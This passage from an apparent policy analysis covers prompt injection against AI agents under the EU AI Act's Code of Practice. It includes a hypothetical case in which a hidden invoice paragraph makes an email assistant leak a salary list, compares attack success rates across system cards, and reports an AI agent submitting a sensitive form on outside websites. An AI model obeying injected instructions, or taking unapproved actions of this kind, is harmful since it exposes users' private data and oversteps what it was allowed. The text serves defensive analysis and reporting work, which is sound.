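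A near miss is an event that came close to being a serious incident, such as when a hijacked agent starts sending out model weights and the limit on outgoing data stops it. The Code sets no deadline for reporting near misses on their own. But the provider must consider them when identifying risks, they can be grounds for updating the Model Report, and patterns among them belong in the report of any serious incident they may be connected to. The red team should mark near misses in its records so that they are easy to find later.

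### A borderline case

Suppose that on a Monday the company behind the email assistant tells its model provider, a large developer, that a hidden paragraph in an invoice made the assistant send a client's salary list to a stranger. The list contains the names, pay and bank details of 300 people. The provider checks its logs and confirms that its model called the mail tool.

There is a case for reporting this within five days, because an outsider has stolen a confidential file and Measure 9.3 includes cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. The leak may also breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and would then belong in the 15-day row. However, the attacker got one file from one client and no further access. The Code's measures are supposed to be read in the light of systemic risk, and if every stolen file counted as serious, the AI Office would receive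 far more reports than it could read.

On Wednesday the provider searches the logs it is allowed to search and finds the same invoice in 90 mailboxes connected to assistants from four companies. Of those assistants, 22 sent out a file. The case for reporting is now much stronger, because a weakness in one model has affected several companies' products.

The provider would be safer counting its five days from Monday, which makes the report due on Saturday, although it could argue that they began on Wednesday, when it learned how far the attack had spread. By Saturday it should report what it knows and state which facts are still missing. Reporting too early would waste a few hours of work, but reporting late could lead to questions about the provider's whole monitoring system.

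If Wednesday's search had found no other victims, the provider could reasonably have decided against reporting. It should still write down who made that decision and why, and keep the logs in case the same invoice appears again. Whether or not the provider reports, the assistant's developer and its client may have separate duties under data protection law.

### Injection results in system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used attacks collected by Gray Swan, the company behind the large public competitions. The table gives results for indirect injection. It includes Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which is not Anthropic's newest model, because Anthropic also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for that model's system card. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results from that card. The other results in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System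 Card* (2026).

| Model | Whose card | Test | Tries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | The same 1,810 attacks, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |
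| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests, with GPT-Red as the attacker | Average per query | 0.21% |

The table gives two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0 and 27.0 per cent, so the two companies can't have tested it under the same conditions. They may have used different attacks, settings or safeguards. The table therefore doesn't establish that Opus 5 is four times as hard to hijack as Astra. OpenAI also notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models.

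Someone could try to correct for this by comparing Astra with Sol. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's test, which would put it at roughly 6 per cent in Anthropic's. That would still be worse than Opus 5, but the calculation assumes that the ratio between Astra and Sol is the same in both tests, and earlier research on entry points found that even the order of models can change.

Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives a rate for Claude Opus 4.8 of 31.5 per cent without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The number of attempts and the type of product also matter. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of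 the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

The attacker also differs between tests. OpenAI's Gray Swan test used attacks selected from two 2026 rounds of the competition. Nobody revised those attacks against Astra, so the test is a fixed suite even though it allows 15 tries. GPT-Red is an automated attacker, but OpenAI also uses it to train its models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a success rate of 3.77 per cent for Sol on OpenAI's own indirect tests. The rate for Astra was 0.21 per cent, an eighteenfold drop, while the Gray Swan rate fell only about threefold. The units differ, but one would expect this gap if some of the improvement is specific to GPT-Red's style of attack.

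Results showing no successful attacks need the same care. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. This is a very good result, but the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, even if the scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks.

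Anthropic's later cards continue the series. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported, but it follows some malicious instructions more often than earlier models. Anthropic announced newer models in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI has understandably dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum, but readers can no longer compare those results from one model to the next.

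VentureBeat compared four developers when Opus 4.8 was current and found no published prompt injection rates for Google's Gemini 3 models. A company considering a newer Gemini model should check that model's documentation for these rates and ask Google for them if they are missing.

### What companies that build on the model are told

The developer of the email assistant can't learn much from a browser test, because its product reads mail. Before it connects a mailbox, it needs answers to more specific questions:

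- Which entry points and tools did the provider test, and what was the success rate for each?
- Which safeguards run automatically through the programming interface, and which exist only in the provider's own app?
- Which tools does the provider advise against combining?
- How will it warn customers about a new attack or a change to the model?

Annex XII of the EU AI Act sets the minimum that providers must tell companies that build on their models. This includes the tasks and types of system the model is meant for, the rules on acceptable use, and how the model interacts with outside software. Annex XII doesn't mention the results of adversarial testing, but Article 53 also requires the documentation to give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A tendency to follow instructions in emails is a serious limitation for an email assistant, so a provider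 that knows about it and leaves it out is taking a legal risk.

The question about safeguards matters most, because a customer may assume that it gets the same protection as users of the provider's own app. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, reports that Opus 5 scored better on safety with the system prompt of Anthropic's own app than through the plain programming interface. Anthropic advises developers to add comparable safeguards themselves. OpenAI measured a similar effect in a simulated office-work test that covered unintended actions generally, not only injections. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8 per cent of cases without written rules on when to ask the user for approval, and in 8.0 per cent with them. Astra improved much less, from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. A customer that leaves those rules out should expect results closer to the higher figures.

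Even published results can be hard to find. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the Opus 5 prompt injection results, which are on page 73, were "a bit buried in the system card" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A two-page note for customers with each new version would help more people than another chapter in the card.

The provider also needs information from customers, who may be the first to notice an attack. Under Measure 9.1, signatories tell customers and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. When the red team finds a weakness that affects customers' products, the provider should warn them privately and suggest a temporary restriction, which it can do without sharing the attack text.

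### The dispute over publication

People who want developers to publish more argue that outsiders can then catch mistakes. Outsiders know that GPT-5.6 Sol got 20.0 per cent in one test and 27.0 in another only because both companies published their results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of Anthropic's November card, thezvi noticed that some of the safeguard results had got worse and thought it odd that Anthropic had allowed this. Published figures also help customers take the problem seriously. VentureBeat writes that security teams treated prompt injection as theoretical until someone quantified it.

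The argument against publishing test results is that attackers read system cards too. If a table shows that a model is weakest when it operates a screen, they know where to start. Publishing working attack text is more dangerous, because an attack that beats one model often works on others, and a lasting fix may take months. OpenAI withholds GPT-Red from outsiders for a similar reason.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is an example of partial public disclosure. It describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have on other organisations' websites, such as submitting a sensitive form. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. However, it briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

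Treating success rates and attack text separately resolves much of the disagreement. An attacker with an ordinary account can find a product's weak entry points in an afternoon, so publishing the success rate for each entry point reveals little. Publishing a working attack could save the same attacker weeks. A provider should therefore publish its success rates, along with the number of tries, the type of attacker, the safeguards in use and the tools connected, but restrict access to the attacks.

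The Code already provides for restricted access. The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions, and outside evaluators can test the model and publish their findings. A provider could also share its attack library with government institutes, as the organisers of the second Gray Swan competition do.

The public then has to trust the people with access, even though the AI Office may be short of staff and an evaluator who depends on a provider's money may be too lenient. The provider can reduce this reliance on trust by committing to a publication date, for instance by publishing each attack a year after the fix unless the attack still works on a current product. Outsiders could then at least check whether the provider had described its past weaknesses accurately.
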